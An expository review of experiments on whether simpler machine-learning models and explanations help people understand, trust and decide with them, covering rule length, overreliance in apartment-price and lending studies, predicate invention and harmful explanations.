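Some longer rules serve a different purpose from shorter ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues use Michalski's 1983 distinction between discriminative and characteristic rules. A discriminative rule picks out the members of a category as quickly as possible, such as "if an animal has a trunk, it is an elephant." A characteristic rule lists what the members have in common, for example "if an animal is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk."

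The first rule is enough for a zoo visitor to identify an elephant, but it would give someone who had never seen one a poor idea of the animal. Similarly, a bank may need only two conditions to separate risky applications from the rest, but if it wants to understand who its risky borrowers are, it may want to know everything that is typical of them.

Learning programs usually look for discriminative rules, because they add a condition only if it helps to exclude cases from other categories. Julius Stecher and colleagues changed the formula a program uses to choose conditions so that it gave more weight to covering the category's own members. The resulting rules were longer and resembled characteristic rules.

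Fürnkranz and colleagues print the rules for poisonous mushrooms that the program learned with each formula. The standard formula gave 11 rules with 13 conditions in total, most of them a single condition such as a foul smell or buff-coloured gills. The changed formula gave 7 rules with 35 conditions. Both lists identify all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in the data and classify no edible ones as poisonous. Which list is simpler depends on whether one counts rules or conditions.

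Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer rules more convincing because the shorter ones often rely on one criterion. That is open to dispute, since anyone can see why a foul smell is suspicious, and this criterion covers more than half of the poisonous mushrooms. The first rule in the list of longer rules combines a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, one ring and a silky stalk. A mushroom expert might recognise a particular species from this description, but most people would probably not know why those features suggest poison.

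### One cause or several

Psychologists have also studied whether people prefer simple explanations, usually without machine learning. In experiments published in 2007, Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain a patient's two symptoms using invented diseases. One disease could cause both symptoms, or two diseases could cause one each. Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, and people preferred the single disease when nothing else distinguished the explanations.

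People were often right to prefer the simpler explanation. If each disease affects 1 person in 20 independently of the others, the chance of having the single disease is 5% and the chance of having both of the others is 0.25%. If the single disease instead affects only 1 person in 1,000, its probability falls to 0.1% and the pair is two and a half times as likely. Lombrozo found that people switched to the complex explanation when the probabilities clearly favoured it, but that they needed disproportionately strong evidence to do so. People who had settled on a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its cause was.

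Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues found a different result in 2017 using explanations that people had written for one another, many from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users ask for plain explanations of complicated things. Simplicity did not predict which explanations people considered good. People preferred explanations that mentioned more causal mechanisms. Zemla and colleagues proposed that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

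The difference probably lies in what the shorter explanation leaves unexplained. In Lombrozo's experiments, the single disease fully accounted for both symptoms, so a second disease would only have added another assumption. Everyday events seldom have one sufficient cause. If someone asks why a bank collapsed and is told only that interest rates rose, they can object that other banks survived. Adding that this bank held long-term bonds and had many uninsured depositors answers the objection.

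Explanations of a model's decision usually cite facts that are already known. When the bank refuses an applicant, her missed payment and her lack of a guarantor are both on record. Mentioning the lack of a guarantor doesn't require her to believe anything uncertain, as adding a second disease to a diagnosis would, and it explains why other people who missed a payment got their loans. Lombrozo's result is therefore a weak argument for shortening such an explanation. It applies better when the explanation includes guesses about facts that nobody has observed.

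A more recent experiment on credit decisions also suggests that one fact is often too few. In early 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues had 280 people rate explanations of a small neural network's judgements about borrowers (*An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*). Some explanations named the most influential facts about a borrower. Others described changes that would have altered the network's prediction. A third type added a change that would have made no difference. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three facts.

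| Facts mentioned | Rated understandable | Rated sufficiently detailed |
|---|---|---|
| One | under 75% | about 35% |
| Two | over 80% | about 50% |
| Three | over 80%, slightly below two | about 60% |

Liedeker and colleagues report very similar patterns for the other qualities they asked about, including plausibility. They describe a "sweet spot" at medium complexity, but the best number of facts depended on the type of explanation. Ratings of understandability rose with every added fact for the plainest type, stayed about level for the second, and fell for the third, which the researchers designed to be the most complex.

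These results are preliminary and cover one task. The comparison of one fact with two or three is also not quite even, because the third type of explanation needs at least two facts, and people rated that type as the most detailed. Because the experiment used only one to three facts, it can show that one is too few, but not whether people would welcome the 17 entries in one of Kononenko's lists.

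### Agreement with what experts know

Experts can distrust a rule for reasons other than its length. In 2000, Michael Pazzani complained that nobody had tested whether people find smaller models more comprehensible. The following year, he published a study with Subramani Mani and William Shankle on which rules medical experts would accept. They ran a rule-learning program on problems that included screening patients for dementia, with and without monotonicity constraints. In this case, the constraints required each condition in a rule to point in the direction that medical knowledge would suggest. The researchers then asked experts how willing they would be to use the rules in practice.

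Suppose a rule predicts dementia for patients who are over 75, forget a short list of words and know today's date. The last condition may reflect an accident in the training data, where the few old patients with poor recall who knew the date happened to have dementia. A physician would object that knowing the date suggests good orientation. Replacing the condition with "don't know today's date" removes the objection without changing the rule's length.

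On average, the experts were more willing to use the rules learned with the constraints, and those rules were at least as accurate as the others. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the program ignored values that generally went with an outcome other than the one the rule predicted. A program can therefore look for this source of plausibility automatically, as it can for brevity, but someone has to supply or estimate the expected directions first.

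The study measured willingness to use a rule, which is close to plausibility but more practical. An expert might find a rule convincing but not use it, for example because the test it requires is expensive. The study's participants also had medical training. Participants who know nothing about mushrooms don't expect a condition to point to one conclusion over another, so a rule can't contradict their expectations, and they may rely more on superficial features such as the number of conditions. The results of Fürnkranz and colleagues may therefore not apply to loan officers, who know their subject.

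### Whether a convincing explanation is a better one

People can have good reasons to find a longer rule more convincing. The additional facts may answer an obvious objection or let an expert check the rule against what she knows. But people can also find a longer rule convincing because they misunderstand it, as seems to have happened with those who thought that longer rules about cities covered more cities. This seems to conflict with Fürnkranz and colleagues' view that a rule must be comprehensible to be plausible.

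The same researchers found another mistake of this kind in a further experiment. They told participants how many films each rule matched and what share of those films it classified correctly. One rule, which predicted that English-language films get bad ratings, matched 995 films and was right about 52% of them. A longer rule, which added that the film came out in 2010, matched 55 films and was right about 53%. The one-point difference is not meaningful, since the second figure has a standard error of almost 7 points. But across the 32 pairs, participants favoured rules with the higher share of correct predictions (tau 0.24), and the number of films a rule matched had no measurable effect on their preference.

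Psychologists call this insensitivity to sample size. It leads people to favour longer rules, because each added condition leaves fewer cases, and a rule can more easily fit a few cases well by chance. A bank that showed its staff each rule's success rate would therefore encourage them to trust the rules most likely to have overfitted.

Biases can also make longer explanations less convincing. In an experiment on forensic evidence by Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013), weak evidence of a suspect's guilt made people less inclined to believe the suspect was guilty. Adding a weak fourth reason for refusing a loan might similarly make the other three less convincing. Whether the bias favours longer or shorter explanations depends on what the writer adds, so no fixed length would avoid it.

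The bank's researchers could not defend the word "explainable" by showing that people find the 4-leaf tree convincing, unless they also knew why people found it convincing. Researchers could check this by including false rules and seeing whether participants find them as plausible as true ones. If participants do, the ratings measure how persuasive the rules are and are little evidence of whether people have good reason to accept them. Fürnkranz and colleagues could not make this comparison, because they deliberately chose topics on which participants could not judge whether a rule was valid.

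An explanation can also become more convincing by becoming less accurate about the model. Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač, who studied groups at risk of coronary heart disease, added "supporting factors" to learned rules. These are facts that are much more common in the group a rule describes than outside it but are not among the rule's conditions. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions. They are useful to a doctor who wants to know what high-risk patients are like, but similar additions could mislead an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her. A letter might explain that she missed a payment and has no guarantor, and add that she rents her home and recently changed jobs, which is true of many borrowers who default. She may well find the longer letter more convincing. But the 4-leaf tree doesn't use housing or job history, so even if she bought a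 house and stayed in her job for ten years, it would still refuse her for the same two reasons.

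## Whether simpler models help people make better decisions

A loan officer might apply the 4-leaf tree perfectly and find it convincing, yet make no better loans with it. At most banks a computer would work out the tree's answer anyway, and the officer would decide when to accept or override it.

Suppose the tree is wrong about a share e of applications, and the officer overrides a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Each override turns a refusal into an approval or the reverse, so she does better than the tree alone only if

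e·h > (1 − e)·f

If a bank's decision tree is wrong about 10% of applications, the officer reviewing its answers has to override wrong ones at more than nine times the rate she overrides right ones, or the bank would do better using the tree alone. For example, if she overrides 5% of the right answers, she must also catch over 45% of the wrong ones. A simpler tree could help by making her less inclined to override right answers, or by making wrong ones easier to notice. Researchers call accepting a model's output even when it is wrong "overreliance."

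### Apartment prices with two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested both possibilities in four experiments with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk used a linear model to help estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway.

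Only the presentation of the model varied. Some people had a model that used two of the facts, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one that used all eight. Within each group, some people saw the model's coefficients (its weights), such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while the rest had a black box with the coefficients hidden. The researchers gave both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area and chose ordinary apartments for which the two predictions agreed when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so the advice was equally good in every group.

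In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, g the person's guess at it, u the person's own estimate and a the actual price, the main measures are

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation from the model = |m − u|

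prediction error = |a − u|

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients made smaller errors than the other groups when predicting what their model would output (t(994) = −12.06). But they did not follow the model significantly more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where people's estimates were on average less accurate than the model's.

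The researchers chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in deviation. The result therefore does not rule out a small benefit from the simpler presentation, but it makes a large one unlikely.

The last two apartments were included to test whether people would notice the model's mistakes. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, almost as much as the whole floor area did, and few buyers would pay that. People who could see the price per bathroom corrected the prediction less than people with a black box did (p = 0.003), even though they seemed best placed to object to it.

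People given any model also estimated the price of a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment less accurately than a comparison group with no model, and people who saw the coefficients did worse than those who didn't.

The table compares the four experiments. "Following" compares the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature model on ordinary apartments. "Correcting" compares visible coefficients with hidden ones on the three-bathroom apartment.

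| Experiment | People | What was new | Following | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Manhattan prices | No significant difference (p = 0.50) | Worse with visible coefficients (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | No significant difference (p = 0.63) | Worse with visible coefficients (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference (p = 0.38) | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
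| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not tested | Worse without the warning (p < 0.001), no significant difference with it (p = 0.996) |

The second experiment checked whether unfamiliarity with Manhattan prices had caused the results, and it had not. The third added a measure called weight of advice, the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves after seeing it:

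weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the prediction and u₂ is their estimate afterwards. Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure can distinguish people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.205).

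### Showing the coefficients and reducing the features

These experiments varied both the number of features and whether people could see the coefficients. Seeing the coefficients caused the failure to correct large mistakes. The number of features had no strong effect on this failure, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used only the two-feature model in the fourth experiment.

The number of features mattered more on ordinary apartments, but apparently only for people who could see the coefficients. In the first two experiments, people with the visible eight-feature model were worse at guessing their model's predictions, strayed further from them, and estimated prices less accurately than the other three groups combined. This is some evidence that people who can see how a model works make better decisions when it has fewer features.

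Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same result in two separate samples, which makes it more credible. It also suggests a remedy other than simplifying the model, since hiding the eight-feature model's coefficients improved people's estimates about as much as replacing it with the two-feature model.

For the bank's researchers, the closest equivalent is choosing whether to show officers the 4-leaf tree, the 40-leaf tree, or only the 40-leaf tree's answers. The apartment experiments give a reason to avoid showing the full 40-leaf tree, but no reason to expect that officers would make better loans with the 4-leaf tree than with only the 40-leaf tree's answers.

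The comparison has several limitations. The participants were members of the public, not estate agents. People with the two-feature model could also see six facts that it did not use. The 2021 version of the paper relates this to the broken leg problem in psychology. A model may predict very well who will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person. Some participants may also have thought a two-feature model was too crude to follow, which could have cancelled out any benefit of understanding it.

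The eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to allow for rooms already counted as bedrooms and bathrooms. Someone who saw that an extra room lowered the predicted price might well have trusted the model less, for a reason unrelated to its number of coefficients.

### Why people missed the mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm done by visible coefficients. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess at the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who knew the coefficients of the two-feature model could work out that it would price the three-bathroom apartment very high, and that number may have pulled up their own estimate. The other explanation is information overload. A screen full of coefficients may keep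 people from noticing that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, so people had no guess of their own to anchor on. Seeing the coefficients still made them worse at correcting the mistake, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

The same experiment tested overload by showing some people a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message made people correct the model more and removed almost all of the difference between visible and hidden coefficients for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a difference in the same direction remained but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10).

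A significant difference in one group and a non-significant one in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ. If the standard errors were similar, the warning reduced the gap by about 2.6 standard errors for the larger apartment, which is unlikely to be chance, and by about 1.3 for the smaller one, which could easily be chance. The overload explanation fits both results, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the larger apartment.

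The third experiment suggests another remedy, which is to have people make their own estimates first. Visible coefficients did no detectable harm when people had estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd apartments. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar proposal from a study published in *Nature Medicine* that August, which suggests that overreliance may fall if users have to commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's output. Neither a warning nor a change in the order of steps simplifies the model.

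### Simple models and black boxes in schools and housing

The apartment experiments used only linear models. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared different types of model. One set of models predicted which Portuguese students were at risk of failing, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

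The researchers recruited 168 people working in school education for one study and 168 working in real estate for the other. Each person used one simple model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box. The black box was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Only some people saw explanations of its predictions from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature.

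For each model, people predicted its output for one student or house and named its most important feature overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it. On neither task was there a significant difference between the simple models and the black boxes. People rated the simple ones as more confusing. (In their discussion, Bell and colleagues write that none of the four measures showed a difference, which doesn't match their own results for confusion.)

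People who worked in education predicted outputs best with the black box that had no explanations, while people in real estate did best with the black box that had SHAP. Both groups were worst at naming the most important feature when they had a decision tree. Many chose the feature in the tree's first question or one near a leaf. Every participant also had information about each feature's overall importance, so the tree diagram seems to have distracted people from an answer they already had.

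Simple models may still be easier to understand than black boxes, even though the studies found no significant difference. For each task, each study collected about 160 answers from people with a simple model and about 160 from people with a black box. If roughly 60% of the answers were right, the difference between the two groups' shares of right answers would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The studies are good evidence against a very large advantage for simple models, but they could easily have missed an advantage of 5 points.

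The averages also combine models that helped with a task and models that hindered it. Some participants misread a question and tried to name the feature that mattered most for the particular student or house instead of for the whole model. Bell and colleagues did not vary the size of each type of model, so their result is evidence about whether trees and linear models are easier to understand than black boxes, but not about whether a small tree is easier to understand than a large one.

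Participants in these studies did not decide which student to tutor or which house to inspect. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that tasks like theirs may misrepresent how people make real decisions, and cite a 2020 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that warns against relying on such tasks.

Their accuracy tests account for the possibility that a simpler model leads to worse decisions just by predicting less accurately, which the apartment experiments had ruled out by design. Assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Among the quarter that each model ranked highest, the best black box was right about 85% of the time and the best simple model about 78%, although their overall accuracy was almost equal, at 89% and 88%. The random forest that participants used was no more accurate than the decision tree on the top quarter, so choosing the tree over that forest would not have given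 the assessors less accurate predictions there.

### One model written as rules or as a score

A doctor can write the same diagnostic rule as a points score or as a set of if-then rules, and the two versions will have different numbers of parts. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman asked whether people also make different decisions with the two versions. They gave people the same model either as a score or as a rule set that gives a "yes" if any one rule matches.

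People relied on the model more when they had the score, and they made more serious errors. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by giving it coefficients that were not whole numbers, people behaved similarly to those who had the rules.

That change would not affect a count of non-zero weights. It made the score look harder but brought people closer to the version with less serious errors. One possible reason is that a sum of small whole numbers looks so simple that people stop asking whether the total is a good guide to the case in front of them. The published abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so the result is more useful as a warning than as a guide to designing scores.

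*On Interpretability and Overreliance*, a 2024 companion workshop paper by Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, compared an interpretable model with a black box. The researchers accounted for each person's prior beliefs to measure when someone relied on the model more than the available information justified. Interpretable models could lead to overreliance, and the amount varied among models that the researchers would have considered equally interpretable.

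Relying more on a model usually improves people's decisions if the model is right more often than they are, as the apartment model was on ordinary apartments. Reliance does harm when people rely on the model as much when it is wrong as when it is right.

### Explanations that people read too much into

An explanation can be easy to understand and still leave people with false beliefs about the model. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people and four ways of explaining a decision tree or a logistic regression. People saw the model's structure, a picture of which inputs lead to which outputs, a ranking of features by importance, or a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the output.

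For each explanation, people judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left open. The picture and the ranking were easier to understand than the model's structure and the counterfactual, but they also led more people to draw conclusions that the explanations didn't support. People who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident.

For example, a bank using the 4-leaf tree refuses an applicant who has missed a payment and has no guarantor, and tells her that it would have approved the loan if she'd had one. This explanation is true and easy to understand, but she might conclude that guarantors matter for every applicant and advise her brother, who has never missed a payment, to find one before he asks for a large loan. The tree doesn't use guarantors for people with a clean record, so the bank would refuse him anyway.

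The study by Xuan and colleagues shows that a comprehension test can miss when people read too much into an explanation. If a researcher asks only about what an explanation conveys, the explanations that people over-interpret most will get the highest scores. The study doesn't show that shorter explanations mislead more, because it varied the kind of explanation and not its length.

Training doesn't necessarily protect people from such mistakes. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave interpretability tools to some of 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI assistance, and explanations in ordinary language led them to rely on it too much. Neither study varied the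 size of a model, but both suggest that an explanation that is easy to understand can discourage people from checking it.

However, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations do reduce overreliance in some settings. They argue that overreliance is not inevitable, because people choose whether an explanation is worth engaging with. If they are right, simplicity should help where a simpler explanation makes it easier to check whether the output is wrong. A list of coefficients doesn't make this easier for the three-bathroom apartment, because it helps people check the model's arithmetic, which is correct, and the mistake is in what the model assumes about bathrooms.

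In workplaces, simple models may also lead to worse decisions. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) combined a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company with other research there, and they state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*.

More recent work on lending gives little sign that the form of an explanation determines how well people decide. Cau and Spano ran controlled studies of loan approval and job candidate screening, comparing explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model. In both tasks, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy and overreliance.

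*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tests simplification more directly, comparing models for loans and online fraud written in four forms: a formula that multiplies features together and three simpler rules. People found all three rules easier than the formula. But when asked how a given condition affected the prediction, they answered correctly 92% to 100% of the time with every form, so simplification had little room to improve basic understanding.

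People's preferences depended on their profession. Respondents who worked in finance or risk chose a "directional rule" in 57% of assessments and a points-based form in 29%. AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and a points-based form in 72%. If a bank let its data scientists pick the form they liked best, it would probably end up with one that its loan officers would not have chosen. These ratings also don't measure which form leads to better loans.

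### Whether simulating a model well means deciding well with it

Researchers often test simulatability because they expect people who can predict a model's output to make better use of it. The apartment experiments are the best test of this here because they measured both in the same people, and the results were mixed. As expected, the group with the visible eight-feature model was worst at simulating the model, strayed furthest from its predictions and estimated prices least accurately. But the group with the visible two-feature model simulated it much better than anyone else, and this didn't help them on ordinary apartments. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients did worse than people who couldn't.

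Simulating a model requires different knowledge from making decisions with it. A person needs to know the price per bathroom to work out the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment. She can see that the prediction is too high only if she knows that few people want three bathrooms and one bedroom, which the model has no information about.

Misunderstanding the model may even have helped people estimate this apartment's price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed that people who couldn't see the coefficients guessed too low when predicting the model's output, apparently because they assumed it would account for the strange layout. These guesses were poor simulations of the model but closer to a sensible price, so people who had just made one had a better starting point for their own estimate.

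These are comparisons between groups. Within a group, people who simulate a model more accurately may well also make better decisions, because they are more careful or better with numbers. That correlation would not show that a simpler model would improve anyone's decisions, since the same people might do just as well with a complicated one.

Sometimes people have to simulate a model by hand to make a decision. A field worker with a points score on a card and no computer has to add up the points herself, and any mistake in the sum could lead to a wrong decision. Results on how accurately people apply small models are directly relevant to her work, but much less relevant to a loan officer who sees a decision tree's output on a screen.

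Simple visible models are also useful beyond individual decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms, which would have taken them much longer to discover with a black box. In a pilot for the third experiment, people with the visible two-feature model made first estimates that were closer to its predictions even before they saw them, perhaps because they had learned its prices per bathroom and per square foot. People with any of the models also estimated ordinary prices better than people without one. So if staff would use a simple model but refuse a complicated one, the simple model could improve their decisions for that reason alone, though these experiments did not test whether people would agree to use it.

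The bank could therefore have a good reason to show the 4-leaf tree to the employee who audits its lending rules and a weaker one to show it to the officer who handles each application. To learn whether the tree improves the officer's decisions, the bank has to give her some applications that the tree gets wrong, because when the tree is right, an officer who understands it will make the same loans as one who just accepts its answers.

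## What names and concepts add that size does not count

The bank's 4-leaf tree is easy to follow partly because loan officers already know what a missed payment and a guarantor are. If the tree instead sorted applicants by whether they belonged to "group G7", a group defined in an appendix, it would still have 4 leaves, but an officer would have to learn the definition before she could use the tree. Counts of leaves, rules or conditions don't measure this difference. It matters most for learning programs that create their own concepts to shorten a model.

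### A program that invents "parent"

Some programs learn rules about how things are related, such as who is whose grandparent. Suppose such a program has a family tree that records only fathers and mothers. It can define "X is a grandparent of Y" with four rules: X is the father of Y's father, the father of Y's mother, the mother of Y's father, or the mother of Y's mother. Each rule has two conditions (for the first, X is the father of some person Z, and Z is the father of Y), so the definition has eight conditions in total.

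The program can also define a new relation, p1, which holds between two people if one is the father or mother of the other. Researchers call this predicate invention. X is then a grandparent of Y if X has the relation p1 to someone who has the relation p1 to Y. The two definitions have 2 conditions each, or 4 in total. The English word for p1 is "parent", but the program has only an arbitrary label for it.

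For an ancestor n generations back, the rules need n × 2ⁿ conditions without p1 and only n + 2 with it, so the saving grows quickly with each generation. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested four such relations on students. They measured size by counting every occurrence of a relation's name or a variable, so "father(X, Z)" counts as 3 symbols. The table gives both counts for the definitions they printed.

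| Relation | Conditions without p1 | Conditions with p1 | Symbols without p1 | Symbols with p1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 4 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 8 | 4 | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 24 | 5 | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 6 | 5 | 30 | 27 |

### Whether the invented concept helped

The experiment took place in April 2016 with cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had passed a course in Prolog, the language the definitions were written in. Schmid and colleagues analysed the answers of 78 of them. Each student worked through all four relations, two with p1 and two without. Half of the design used the words "father" and "mother", and the other half replaced them with q1 and q2. The relation students had to understand was always labelled p.

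The measure of comprehensibility was a score out of 7 for each relation. Five questions asked whether the relation held between two given people, and two asked for whom it held. The students saw the relation's definition again when the questions began, so this score hardly depended on memory, unlike the group's formal definition of comprehensibility.

Average scores were higher with "father" and "mother" than with q1 and q2 for all four relations. The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather (an estimated 1.55 points, p = 0.03), though it was close for great-grandparent (1.12 points, p = 0.069). The definitions were the same size under both sets of names, so counting conditions or symbols could not have predicted these differences.

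The invented concept, p1, did not help in general. The clearest sign of a benefit was for great-grandparent, where p1 removes 19 of 24 conditions. It appeared only among students who had the meaningless names and answered the questions before naming the relation. They scored about 1.6 points higher with p1, but this could be chance (p = 0.09). The effect may be small partly because the long definition lists every combination of fathers and mothers, and a student who notices this has already worked out the concept "parent".

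No student saw p1 under the name "parent", so the experiment can't show how much that name would have added. It compares an invented concept that has a meaningless label with no invented concept.

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the benefit of meaningful names as unconfirmed, because such names did not consistently make the students answer faster. Schmid and colleagues conclude from the scores that the benefit is confirmed. Scores are the better evidence here, since Fürnkranz and colleagues themselves define comprehensibility by how many mistakes people make.

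Schmid and colleagues also asked the students to give each relation p a meaningful name.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Average score after a wrong name | Average score of all 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

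Students who recognised a relation made fewer mistakes with it. Recognition may not have caused the better scores, because a student who understands a definition can both name it and apply it. Telling students to think of a name before they answered the questions did not generally help. But in a pilot study with 16 computer science students in London, some wrote names on their question papers without being asked, presumably because it made the work easier.

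The last column is evidence against a simple link between size and comprehensibility. Great-grandparent had by far the longest definition and the highest average score, while ancestor had one of the shortest definitions and the lowest average score. The definition of ancestor refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of an ancestor of Y. A reader may have to apply it several times to answer one question, but the count of conditions includes each one only once. Task order could also have contributed to the low score, since everyone saw ancestor last and may have been tired.

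The two versions of grandfather, as printed, do not define the same relation. The version without p1 correctly requires X to be the father of one of Y's parents, but the version with p1 requires X to be a parent of Y's father, which includes the paternal grandmother and leaves out the maternal grandfather. If the students saw these versions, this error could be one reason so few of them gave the correct name.

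### Understanding a rule that nobody could find

A definition can be useful even when its concepts are new to the reader. In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a demanding test for learning programs, which he called "ultra-strong" machine learning. A program passes if people perform better once they are told what it has learned than they do by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration, in 2018.

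Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as an invented problem in chemistry. One of 22 students worked out the rule from examples. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions like those about family trees, and 5.2 after seeing the four rules that a program had learned. Practice can't explain most of the gain, because another 21 students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.3. The experiment shows that people can apply an unfamiliar rule they could not find themselves. It did not compare a shorter version of the rule with a longer one.

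### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game's different appearance made it harder for people to rely on their knowledge of noughts and crosses.

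Everyone learned the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's territories in a potential winning line whose third territory is empty. They then practised on positions they could win in one, two or three moves. Half of them also saw explanations based on a program's learned strategy. For a win in one move, the strategy is to make the winning move. For a win in two, it is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, since your opponent can block only one pair. For a win in three, it is to make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it, you have a position you can win in two.

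The main sample came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ai and colleagues kept the 58 people whose initial scores were close to average, 29 in each group. The explanations made no detectable difference to performance on wins in one move, improved it on wins in two (p = 0.028), and reduced it on wins in three (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues ran the experiment to test two limits that they had proposed for a useful explanation, and they took the results as support for both. One concerns how much a person can learn. They suppose that people learn rules by searching among possible sets of rules, and that an explanation does harm if the number of possible sets exceeds

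B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of rule templates, p is the number of basic relations, j is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n is the number of rules that everyone in the group can take in. Ai and colleagues estimated n as 2 for the Mechanical Turk group and 4 for a small group of students. With m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, the limit is 1,024 possible sets of rules for the first group and about a million for the second. The strategy for winning in three moves has 7 rules, which gives about 34 billion possible sets.

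Because m, p and j are the same throughout, the comparison depends only on whether a strategy has more than n rules. The limit is therefore just a maximum number of rules, which differs for each group of readers.

The other limit concerns how much work an explanation saves. Ai and colleagues measure the work of applying a strategy by adding up the symbols that a computer handles at each step, including the contents of the board. An explanation helps only if applying it takes less work than a solution that uses only the basic rules of the game. The strategy for winning in one move fails this test because it adds nothing to those rules. The strategy for winning in two moves passes because players can count pairs instead of imagining each possible reply. This strategy is short because it uses a concept the players had just learned.

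The evidence for these limits is preliminary. Ai and colleagues estimated n from what participants in the same experiment wrote about their strategies, so the limit has not yet been shown to predict results for new people. They tested three kinds of position, and under a common correction for three tests, which requires p-values below 0.017, the harm remains significant but the benefit does not. Only nine students remained in the student comparison, two of whom had no explanations. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which Ai and colleagues attribute to adults' familiarity with the game and to middle-school pupils being overwhelmed.

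If people can take in only a few new rules at a time, the order in which they meet them should matter. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai and Langer (2022) taught beginners merge sort, which sorts a list by sorting parts of it and merging the results. They found that presenting the concepts in order of increasing complexity helped, even though the order doesn't change the size of what people learn.

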